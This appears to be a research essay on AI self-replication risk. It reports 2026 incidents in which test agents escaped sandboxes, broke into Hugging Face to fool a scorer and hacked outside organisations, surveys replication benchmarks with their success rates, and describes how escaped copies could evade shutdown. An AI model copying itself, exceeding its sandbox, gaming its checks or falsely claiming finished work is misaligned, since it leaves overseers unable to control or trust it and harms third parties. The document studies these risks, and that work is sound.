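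Shutting down the copies would also be legally difficult. One participant in the discussion under Segerie's post knew of no law in any country that forbids an autonomous AI system from existing, provided it obeys other laws. Dozens of governments would have to cooperate against the copies, or a few would have to attack computers in other countries. States have sometimes taken such measures against nuclear programmes, but they might not think it worth the effort to stop AI systems that do freelance programming and commit petty fraud.

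They might not even want to remove it. Some copies could behave like small companies, doing useful work for willing customers, and a government that restricted them might also hamper legitimate AI businesses. The same participant put the chance of a very cautious response, one that included hunting down all autonomous AI systems, at only about 60%. Ngo answered that the response would depend on scale, and that the authorities would have many ways to detect and suppress agents that used millions of dollars of computing power and were in effect large criminal organisations.

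This is a reasonable answer about a large population that commits obvious crimes. It is weaker for a population that grows slowly and harms few people at first, because the incentive to act comes late, when there are more copies to remove. Anyone who believes that the controls exist must still explain why the people who hold them would use them in time. The LessWrong post offers a partial explanation, arguing that theft costs the owners of computing power money, so they will pay to prevent it whether or not any government asks them to. But that covers only stolen hardware, since a hosting company loses nothing when a copy pays its bills.

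### More copies of the same model

Ngo's second objection is that replication would be a poor route to power even if the controls failed and a population of copies survived. For models of roughly human ability or slightly above, he considers ARA overrated as a danger compared with AI systems that subvert important human institutions. But he agrees that it would be terrible if superintelligent systems, meaning those far beyond human ability, replicated.

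He reasons that an escaped model would be the best in the world for perhaps a few months, until its developer or a competitor trained a better one. To keep up, the rogue copies would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, while hiding from the authorities and using a small fraction of the hardware. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other AI systems, some of them also badly aligned, on very sensitive work. A system could do grave harm without leaving its developer's servers, by misusing the access the company had given it.

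Ngo compares rogue agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea might cause trouble, but it would fall further behind as the others progressed. If the United States and China had the will to stop their own race, they could stop North Korea's programme too.

The LessWrong post updates this argument for 2026. According to the post, frontier AI companies already use a double-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power, and might use more than half within a few years. An escaped frontier model would face millions or even billions of running copies of similar models, many of them working on computer security. It might seize some neglected hardware and fine-tune itself a little, but training a competitive successor would be much harder with several orders of magnitude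 less computing power than the companies have. Its main advantage would be a willingness to commit crimes, which human criminals with AI tools also have.

Another reply to Segerie gives an economic reason for doubt. If an agent can earn more than its computing costs, a company can run the same kind of agent and keep the profit. Competition between companies should then lower the price of AI services, or raise the price of computing, until an agent that has to pay for its own computing has little margin left. The commenter did not find this reassuring, since it implies that companies will build most of the machinery of replication without anyone treating any step as a red line. The argument also does not cover agents that steal their computing power.

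The LessWrong post was responding to an earlier post on adaptive computer worms, whose author replied that the copies would not have to compete with frontier models because such agents are specialists. They need to be good only at breaking in, copying themselves and avoiding detection, just as a biological virus does a great deal of harm without being good at anything else. They also use stolen resources, while defenders have to pay for theirs. The LessWrong author answered that how good a worm must be at breaking in depends on the defences. Once frontier models have attacked a system repeatedly and other models have repaired the faults they found, a weaker worm should fail to break in.

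That is probably right about systems whose owners make these repairs. But a small hospital that still runs an operating system from 2001 has the same weaknesses however good the best defensive model is. Critics sometimes conclude too much from the comparison with frontier developers. It gives good reason to doubt that rogue copies would overtake the leading laboratories or seize control of the world, but much less reason to doubt that they could do serious damage. Another reply to Segerie described a scenario in which humans kept overall control but replication wrecked the banking system and compromised most connected devices, a digital disaster on the scale of a major solar flare.

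### METR's change of priorities

METR moved away from treating replication as a special case in November 2024, when it gave a replication-specific evaluation threshold lower priority in favour of broader measures of autonomy. Ngo had already reported that "Paul" (apparently Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation METR grew out of) regretted how much people had come to confuse the replication benchmark with a threat.

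The second objection helps to explain why an evaluator might prefer the broader measures. To replicate, an agent has to complete a long series of tasks without help and recover from its mistakes. Conducting AI research unaided or running a complicated cyberattack would take much the same ability, and either might do more harm than replication. An agent could be good at both and still fail a replication test because it was bad at finding paid work. An evaluator is more likely to recognize that agent as dangerous by using a general measure, such as the length of task it can complete alone. With a general measure, evaluators also don't have to decide which fraud or which cloud company a realistic replication test should include.

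Broad measures can show that agents are becoming more autonomous without showing when a developer should worry about losing control of one. Giving replication tests a lower priority is a judgement about where to direct effort, and it doesn't establish that escaped copies would be harmless or easy to stop.

### A threshold as a warning

One participant in the discussion with Ngo agreed that ARA alone was not a very compelling threat but defended the replication threshold as a reasonable way to put some bound on danger. A model that cannot keep a few copies of itself running is unlikely to manage the harder things a rogue system would need to do to cause a catastrophe. Once a model can do this, it needs only a moderate ability to improve itself before the situation looks worrying, and testers would struggle to rule out every route to self-improvement because there are so many.

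Ngo accepted that ARA rules out most danger of this kind, but said this was because the bar is so low. He first said that most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power, then conceded that an agent would probably have to be a decent software engineer. He still expected a considerable gap between a model that could replicate and one with the expert or superhuman hacking skills that more plausible threats require.

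A low threshold is useful as a warning, up to a point, because it gives developers time to prepare. But a low threshold is also most informative before any model crosses it. After that, developers need other tests to distinguish a model that would be a nuisance outside its developer's control from one that would be a disaster.

Replication tests are also limited as a warning because they measure what an agent can do when asked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate at self-replication is not equivalent to the risk of it, and that evaluators should also look at whether agents replicate without control during realistic work. The AI Security Institute still gives a reason to measure ability. It cites experiments in which models tried to copy out their own weights to preserve their values, and suggests that the main barriers to this happening in the wild may be limits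 on what models can do rather than a lack of motivation. If so, tests of ability track the main current barriers.

Rogue copies, even weak ones, also pose a more direct problem. If governments slowed AI development because it had become too dangerous, the copies would be under no obligation to stop. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate a pause could easily restrict rogue agents too. His opponent thought this would reduce the risk but not remove it, since human projects have employees whom the authorities can trace, and rogue agents might not. The opponent guessed that powerful AI systems in the wild could make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The concern is fair, whatever the exact number, because the copies fall further behind the frontier only while someone keeps advancing it.

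The LessWrong post suggests that early rogue agents might reduce the overall danger by serving as a warning, prompting people to work on safety while the damage was still limited. A commenter objected that a good warning is dramatic and does little harm, and that rogue agents might be the opposite, a background nuisance that people gradually got used to. A laboratory test that triggers precautions in advance is a much less harmful warning than an escape.

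The LessWrong author eventually conceded most of what the threshold's defenders want. In reply to a commenter, the author explained that the post was mainly about models behind the frontier, and agreed that developers of frontier models capable of ARA should face much greater scrutiny and stricter demands on alignment. It is possible, then, to reject Segerie's point of no return and still want replication to trigger precautions. How strict those precautions should be depends on four factual questions:

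1. Do deployment safeguards stop working when a model becomes able to replicate, or do they stop when its weights leave the developer's custody, whoever takes them?
2. How well can current models replicate, and how much of their success comes from test environments that researchers have made easy to break into?
3. Could defenders find and shut down self-sustaining copies faster than new ones appeared, including copies in countries that did not cooperate?
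4. Could the copies obtain enough money and hardware to become numerous enough to matter, in competition with developers and states that have far more of both?

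## Whether safeguards end at replication or at loss of the weights

When a model copies itself to a rented server, its developer loses control of a copy of the weights and an agent begins to spread. Either can happen without the other, though stories of escaped AI usually combine them. A thief may run a stolen model that cannot copy itself, and an agent may copy its scaffold to a hundred machines while the weights stay on the provider's servers. If replication is what ends the safeguards, they should still work against the thief but fail against the hundred agents. If loss of the weights is what ends them, they should fail against the thief but still work against the agents.

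### Four cases compared

The developer of a model that can replicate may hold it securely, with no copies elsewhere. Someone may instead run the model from published or stolen weights. An agent built on the model may copy only its own text files and scaffold, so every copy still depends on the hosted model. Or a copy may have its own weights and pay its own costs, which is the case assumed in the earlier table of safeguards.

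| Safeguard | Model held securely | Weights run by a person | Agent that copies only text files and scaffold | Self-sustaining copy with its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Work, if the developer switches them on | Gone | Work, if the provider recognises the agent's requests | Gone |
| Account bans | Work | No account to close | Work until the agent finds another account or provider | No account to close |
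| Rollback and patching | Reach every user | Reach only people who choose to update | Reach every copy that uses the provider | Reach only copies that accept them |
| Sandboxes, human approval and spending caps | Work, if the developer enforces them well | At the person's discretion | Lost on machines that nobody supervises | Lost |
| Someone the law can hold responsible | The developer and its customers | The person, if police can find them | Often the owner of the account that pays | Perhaps nobody |

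Filters, monitoring, bans and rollback all stop working once the weights have been taken, even if only one person is running a single copy. They still work on an agent that has copied itself a hundred times, provided it needs the hosted model. The critics are therefore right that safeguards acting on the model end with loss of the weights, not with replication. But safeguards that act on the agent's computer, such as a sandbox or a human reviewer, stop working as soon as the scaffold runs on a machine that nobody supervises, even if the weights never leave.

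The ability to replicate does not by itself remove any of these safeguards. A developer that discovers its model passes every replication test can still filter, log and withdraw the model. Defenders of the threshold can accept this and still argue that the ability matters, because it may help a model escape and would make the consequences worse if the weights got out some other way.

### Weights that a person runs

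Suppose a gang steals the weights of a hosted model and uses them to write fraudulent emails. The developer cannot read the gang's requests, because they no longer pass through its servers. If it withdraws the model, paying customers lose access but the gang's copy keeps running. If it trains a new version that recognises this kind of fraud, the gang will keep using the stolen one. Monitoring and rollback have both failed, even though the model may be unable to rent a server or earn the money to pay for one.

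Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as losing them, but with the developer's consent. A hosting company that offers an open-weight model to its customers can add filters and logs, so some users remain under some supervision. But a user who objects to the host's rules can download the weights and run the model on a machine without those filters or logs.

Hugging Face ran into this difference in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion by AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked requests containing large volumes of real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own hardware. They worked through a log of more than 17,000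 events in hours instead of the days they would normally have expected, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

The lack of filters helped here, and Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before they need one. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But an attacker with the same model files could have used them just as freely, and no provider could have refused requests from either side.

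Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer apply most safeguards to any dangerous ability the model has. A model that gives excellent advice on making poisons but cannot open an email account would fall far below any replication threshold. If its developer took this as permission to publish, the developer would lose the ability to monitor or withdraw a model that it had good reason to monitor.

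Kinniment and colleagues defined ARA so that a model without it would pose limited risk even if leaked. They reason that such a model could not gather money and copies by itself. This is a reasonable argument about harm the model might do on its own, but it applies much less to misuse, because a person who wants help with a poison needs only one copy and perhaps a few hours.

### Agents that copy only their text files

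An agent can also spread without copying any weights. OpenClaw, which drew intense public interest from late January 2026, is an open-source agent whose scaffold anyone can download. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that describe its personality and instructions. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers what might happen if such agents began to copy themselves.

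Its example is deliberately harmless. Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself with a cloud company where she has an account. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to create a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over its personality files and starts the new agent. By morning there are two agents with the same personality and much the same aims. The case becomes worrying if Alice stops paying attention, or if the agent moves to a server she does not control.

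Copying an agent's text files is far easier than copying a model's weights. The essay allows a generous one megabyte for the files, including any notes the agent has made, and assumes one terabyte for the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model. On a slow home connection that uploads ten megabits a second, the files would take about a second and the weights a little over nine days. The server that receives the files needs no specialised processors, because the model runs elsewhere, and the essay notes that several companies offer free hosting that would be good enough to start with.

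A provider that recognises the copies' requests can refuse them all at once. It can also change the model the copies run on. When it corrects a fault or retires an old version, every copy gets the replacement, even if its text files contain instructions to avoid updates.

But the provider has to notice the agent first. As the essay explains, an agent like this uses few resources and looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. It could also split a suspicious task into pieces that look innocent separately. If one provider banned it, it could open an account with another, and some of the accounts it used might belong to people who didn't know about the agent.

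The essay describes several other ways to intervene. Hosting companies could shut down the agent's server, which is easy if the server is on an ordinary commercial service and much harder if the agent has hidden it or spread itself across a distributed system. Financial companies could block its cards. Cryptocurrency would be harder to block, because an agent might move to new tokens faster than anyone could suppress the old ones. Security researchers might find flaws that let them disable a popular scaffold, though its maintainers would be fixing such flaws too. The essay concludes that shutdown could range from simple to very difficult.

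The essay's most difficult case combines an open-weight model with hosting that has no gatekeepers. One project, Moltbunker, claimed to offer such hosting to AI agents. The essay says it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year. An agent with access to both would no longer need the provider's hosted model. It could download a published model and connect its existing scaffold to that, without stealing any weights. The agent would then have the published model's abilities, which might be much weaker, but the original provider could no longer stop it.

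So an agent that copies only its text files stays under a provider's control as long as no good enough model is available elsewhere. The essay reported that, at the time, only the most sophisticated models could function as long-running agents, and it predicted that more models would, including open ones. Each capable open-weight release therefore weakens the provider's power over these agents, even if the agents do not improve.

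The likely harms are fairly modest at first. The essay expects scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power, and compares the agents to computer viruses, which do society a great deal of harm without threatening its survival. Even a nuisance can be hard to eliminate. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to take down the malicious program Emotet, but within a year it was spreading again. The essay also expects the agents that spread most successfully to become more common, with small edits to their text files acting as mutations, so it urges companies to act early.

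This is a forecast supported by a worked example. The author knew of no good measurements of how reliably OpenClaw agents complete long tasks, and public claims ranged from calling them general intelligence to dismissing them as pure hype. The point about control does not depend on such measurements, because an agent could be excellent at copying itself and still stop as soon as its provider refused to answer its requests.

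### What a self-sustaining copy adds

A stolen model run by a gang and a self-sustaining copy are almost the same to the developer, who cannot watch, correct or withdraw either one. But unlike the self-sustaining copy, the gang's copy has an operator, whom police can arrest and who may also lose interest.

When people are determined to keep a model running, its copies can persist almost as long as those of a model that replicates autonomously. An intelligence service that stole a model could run it for decades, and a profitable company could keep one running by replacing employees who leave. These copies depend on people wanting to run them, but autonomous replication lets copies persist even if nobody does.

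An operator may also restrain a model for selfish reasons. A gang that uses one for small frauds would probably not want it to attack a hospital and draw the attention of national police. Other operators would make a model more dangerous than it would be alone. Without an operator, a copy's behaviour depends on its training and whatever instructions it carries, and nobody can change either.

Defenders of the replication threshold can therefore concede that safeguards on the model end when the weights leave the developer's control, and still argue that replication determines whether the unsafeguarded model lasts. This gives developers a reason to be more careful with the weights of a model that can sustain itself, and to test whether open-weight models can replicate, since nobody can recall them.

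### Human-run replication for profit

The reply to Segerie that expected competition between companies to reduce rogue agents' earnings also argued that people would run replicating systems for profit before any system could operate without human help. Suppose a company makes money selling AI services, so it rents more computing power. It collects data on the system's performance and lets the system learn from this in whatever direction increases profit. Because setting up servers is tedious, the company has the AI rent them and start new copies. The system now adapts and reproduces, but the company's engineers can still shut down any copy that malfunctions. The reply suggested that this might already be happening.

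The proposed order is plausible because a person can supply whatever the agent lacks. For example, an agent that cannot pass an identity check can still replicate if its owner passes the check for it. A business only needs the agent and its owner to make money together, while full ARA requires the agent to manage everything without help.

*Personality Self-Replicators* offers some evidence that people will try to build agents that sustain or replicate themselves. By early 2026, people had experimented with agents meant to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and newly issued cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts failed and some succeeded, but the essay describes the successes as hard to separate from hype, because one of the products being sold was advice on making money with agents. The essay also mentions an entrepreneur who wants to create and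 release self-replicating agents, apparently because the idea is exciting.

The safeguards that remain in such a business again depend on who has the weights. If the company rents access to a hosted model, the provider can monitor its use of the model and cut off access. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only its managers can monitor the model or shut it down, and they earn money from every copy. The reply considered these systems slightly less alarming than autonomous ones because ordinary laws still apply to the managers. Such a system would have to pay, persuade or blackmail them before it could act freely.

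The change from human-run to autonomous replication may have no obvious date. An engineer might approve every new server in the first year, glance at a weekly list in the second, and look only when an alarm sounds in the third. If the company still controls the passwords, bank account and cloud contract, it can turn the system off even then. It loses that ability when the copies obtain their own accounts and money. A regulator checking whether control had lapsed would therefore learn more by asking who could stop the copies than who had started them.

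If the reply is right, a threshold at full autonomy is awkward because companies will already be operating large populations of nearly autonomous copies when a model first passes an unaided replication test. The threshold would still mark the loss of the human operator, but it would come too late to serve as a warning of harms that depend only on having many copies.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

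If safeguards depend on custody of the weights, a developer that keeps the weights can apply those safeguards, but it may fail to do so or apply them badly. Several incidents in 2026 showed how much could go wrong while the developer still held the model.

The best documented case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, the models were running on its own research servers, in sandboxes that should have isolated them from the internet. The models still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, was responsible for most of the activity. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was available to customers, also took part.

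Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

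Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing which model was involved. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. A separate security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its test, and on 20 July, nine days after the breach began, it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

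OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, other responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the software service the agents were using. They repaired what they found, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice several signs and to act on others.

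Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and blocked the test altogether the next day. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but it found one more version on 29 July. OpenAI needed more than a week after making the connection to finish the shutdown, even though it was working on its own servers and had full authority to turn anything off.

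Some of the damage was permanent. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file belonging to a related security benchmark, and had placed some private data in public repositories. Replacing credentials makes the old ones useless, but nobody can be sure of recalling data that has been public. In a forensic account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed. It found no sign that the agents had altered any of its public models or datasets.

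OpenAI's network isolation failed under attack, and OpenAI was not using several other safeguards. It had turned off its cybersecurity filters so that the test would measure the models' full abilities, and it was not running the monitors that read models' written reasoning on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also reports that using ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold could make the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

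These results suggest that custody gave OpenAI effective tools it had not used. However, OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew about the incident, and catching the same behaviour again is easier than catching something new. The outside investigators had also agreed not to assess whether the safeguards were effective, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

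The agents' programs ran on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but the models directing them never left OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore stop all of the agents by stopping the models, as with agents that copy only their text files. Security writer Bruce Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after an experiment went wrong. Schneier on Security uses the comparison to raise a question about legal responsibility, and it is reasonable for that purpose. But the worm carried everything it needed to each new machine, so its creator had no way to stop all the copies.

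OpenAI could stop the agents, but that was of little use while nobody knew it could. When Hugging Face made its announcement, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one, so it did not know which provider, if any, to contact. Any plan that relies on providers to cut off misbehaving agents has the same weakness, because a victim sees commands from rented or hijacked machines and may be unable to tell which company's model is writing them.

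The attack also faded partly because the agents ran out of time, as each had a limited budget for its task. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, though partly because the agents had found little there that helped them. Self-sustaining copies would not have had the same time limit. This is perhaps the clearest practical illustration of what replication would add, because 700 capable and cooperative agents disappeared largely because their budgets in OpenAI's test ran out.

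The earlier agents left behind keys and code that outlasted them. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. The intrusion passed from one group of agents to another through notes in a shared store, without any agent copying itself. A replication test would probably miss this kind of persistence.

Agents used the regained access to take administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters that day, and read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI's list of what the agents took does not include model weights. The company later moved the weights of the research models into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. Defenders of the replication threshold have a good argument that a developer's custody is only as secure as its computers, and that a model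 that can take control of those computers may eventually be able to end that custody by itself.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing a fictional exercise that required it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

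The earliest intrusions dated from April, so Anthropic took almost three months, if not longer, to discover them. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it made the announcement. The models had used only basic techniques. Anthropic found the intrusions in old records, which suggests that no alarm had interrupted them and that the runs simply ended. By the time Anthropic found them, it was months too late to prevent whatever the models had seen or changed inside those organisations.

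These models did little that was sophisticated compared with OpenAI's agents, and the failure was more ordinary. The tests were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice. Stronger precautions triggered by a replication threshold might have helped if they had included better isolation and monitoring during tests. A threshold that applied only when a model was ready for release would have come too late, because all the known intrusions by Anthropic's models happened during testing.

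Anthropic had records of what happened because the models had been running in tests under its control, and it could at least use those records to identify the victims and warn them. If somebody had stolen the same models and run them elsewhere, the two organisations that hadn't noticed the break-ins might never have learned of them.

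## What replication experiments have shown

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without moving their own weights, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they could have set up working copies elsewhere. Researchers have tested that ability directly since 2023, mostly on closed laboratory networks. The best success rates have risen from almost nothing to about 80%, but the rates are hard to compare because some researchers give the agent its weights and a computer to copy them to, while others make it obtain one or both.

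### Early agents and easy tasks

The first results, now dated, come from 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from two versions of GPT-4, one version of Claude and three scaffolds. The simplest agent could reason in writing and run commands. The other three could also browse the web and delegate parts of a task to new sub-agents. Each agent tried each of the twelve tasks once.

The easiest task was to find a password on a computer, and one of the hardest was to phish a real student, who had agreed to take part. Three tasks were more directly about replication. The agent had to install GPT-J, an older open-weight model, on a rented server, write a new language-model agent, and make itself restart whenever its machine did. The researchers supplied an Amazon cloud account for the server task, so the agent did not have to open or pay for one.

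The agents often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they did not recover when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one agent took more than 100 actions after researching the wrong person, who had the same name as the student. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation.

That conclusion applies only to models that are now more than three years old, but the choice of tasks still matters. The researchers chose tasks with different kinds of obstacles so that the scores would not all jump when a single ability improved. A gradual rise in scores on a test like this is therefore partly a result of how the researchers selected the tasks.

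### Copying to a computer that researchers supplied

The first reports of complete copies came from Fudan University in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves as a running instance on the local device. Each agent's working folder already contained the weights and scaffold. To succeed, the agent had to start one program to run the model and another to run the scaffold, and the copy had to work separately from the original.

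The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. Neither refused in any trial. In three trials the Llama agent failed to identify what a copy needed, and sometimes started a dummy program in place of the model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were trying to use the same network port and shut down the one that ran its own model, which ended the attempt.

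Pan and colleagues first saw an agent copy itself between two machines on a local network. They then moved to a single isolated server for safety, so the original and the copy shared a machine in the ten counted trials. They also reported successful runs in which an agent told its new copy to replicate itself.

In their second paper, from March 2025, Pan and colleagues tested many more models on a harder task. They gave each of 32 models ten trials, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest. The agent had to copy itself into a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer. To obtain the container, it had to log in to a simplified imitation of a cloud service, using credentials in its instructions. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was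 missing and install it.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best, built on Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. The harder task probably lowered the scores, since Qwen2.5-72B had succeeded in 90% of trials in December and no model exceeded 70% in March.

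Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, also tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of 0.69. No model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that replication emerges at a certain level of general ability. However, a system with a 10% chance of success in each trial would still fail ten in a row about 35% of the time. Some of the 21 systems with no successes may therefore have been able to replicate occasionally, and the boundary could be less sharp than it looks.

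### The dispute over the red line

Whether these systems crossed a red line depends on which line is meant. The Fudan agents had no help during the trials, but the researchers had told them to replicate, which amounts to the human approval that the IDAIS red line requires. However, that line concerns ability, and an agent that can copy itself when told to can presumably do so unprompted. On a literal reading, then, the Fudan researchers were right that their agents crossed it.

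Critics replied that this sets a very low bar. Copying a folder and starting two programs takes about 30 steps of ordinary computer administration, which language models already did fairly well in 2024. In the March tests, the folder included scripts for starting the model. The agents did not find or pay for a machine, and the researchers could have ended any trial by turning off their server. The experiments were well short of ARA, and the word "surpassed" in the first paper's title overstates what they demonstrated.

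OpenAI and Google had reported that their models posed little risk of self-replication, although those models ranked above the models tested at Fudan on public tests of general ability. Pan and colleagues argue that the companies had not elicited their models' full abilities, and criticise them for not publishing their scaffolds in enough detail. The Fudan scaffold made the model write down what it understood, what was missing and what it had learned, then plan three steps ahead. Pan and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because a better scaffold can raise a model's score.

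But the companies' tests also differed from Fudan's, so a model could fail theirs and pass Fudan's without either result being wrong. According to a comparison in the March paper, Google's tests included getting access to its cloud service, and OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Both companies asked the agent to install a small model called Mistral-7B, whereas Fudan asked it to copy itself.

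Some of the Fudan researchers' more alarming claims have less evidence behind them. In one scenario, an agent read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and it copied itself to another machine. The researchers describe this as self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. However, the prompt had asked the agent to keep the system operating and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade, and making a copy was an obvious way to do that. In a separate test, which they ran once, they told an agent to prevent its process from being killed, and it set up a background service that restarted the process whenever they stopped it. This is good evidence that the agent could keep a program running, but it was following instructions.

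The Fudan experiments establish that copying was no longer very difficult by the end of 2024 if the weights and a suitable machine were available. To find out whether a model could replicate in the wild, researchers had to test how it would get the machine.

### A separate test for each ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) took this approach with RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench has 20 evaluations, each containing several related tasks. (The Institute's announcement gives the total as 65 tasks in its main text but 86 in a figure caption.) The evaluations cover stealing weights, obtaining money and computing power, making copies, and keeping the copies running. Agents work in a closed environment where services such as cloud companies and payment processors are simulated when possible.

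The Institute tested seven leading models. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine evaluations. The measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It is reasonable for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but too generous if the first failure would close an account or alert a security team.

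Models were good at tasks with clear interfaces. They could navigate a cloud company's website, rent a server of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simple identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to get past realistic security around the weights and to set up copies that would last. The Institute expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after its tests.

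Some failures may have had little to do with ability. Agents claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, stopped early, or refused after noticing that they were in a simulation. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical. A low-scoring model might therefore be more capable than its score indicates.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a steep rise in success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* singled this out as a particularly concerning improvement, but reported AISI's view that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

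A score of 60% on separate tasks is very different from a 60% chance of replicating. If replication required four stages in a row and an agent had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Real agents could improve their chances by retrying failed stages, but they would also have to avoid attention throughout. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a model with a perfect score would not necessarily try to replicate without instructions.

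According to AISI, models in 2025 were best at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining computing power and money) and worse at copying themselves and keeping access to the new machines. Copying went well in the Fudan experiments, probably because the task was easier. A Fudan agent had to start one copy in a prepared container, while one of AISI's copying tasks requires an agent to deploy copies across a network and checks whether those copies can do the same.

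### Breaking into the next machine

Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to obtain a server password, copy a model's files onto that server and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers built the websites themselves and gave each one a single, easily exploited flaw. They tried 22 versions of the prompt, some of which presented the task as a contest or a safety test.

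The agents built on Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT are hosted models, so the researchers had the agents that used them install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead of their own. The results below are for the first target. The last column leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
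|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
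| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, especially since describing the task differently could get around them. But it raises some success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it cooperated and in 15% of all its runs. For Qwen3.5-122B, the corresponding rates were 19% and 7%.

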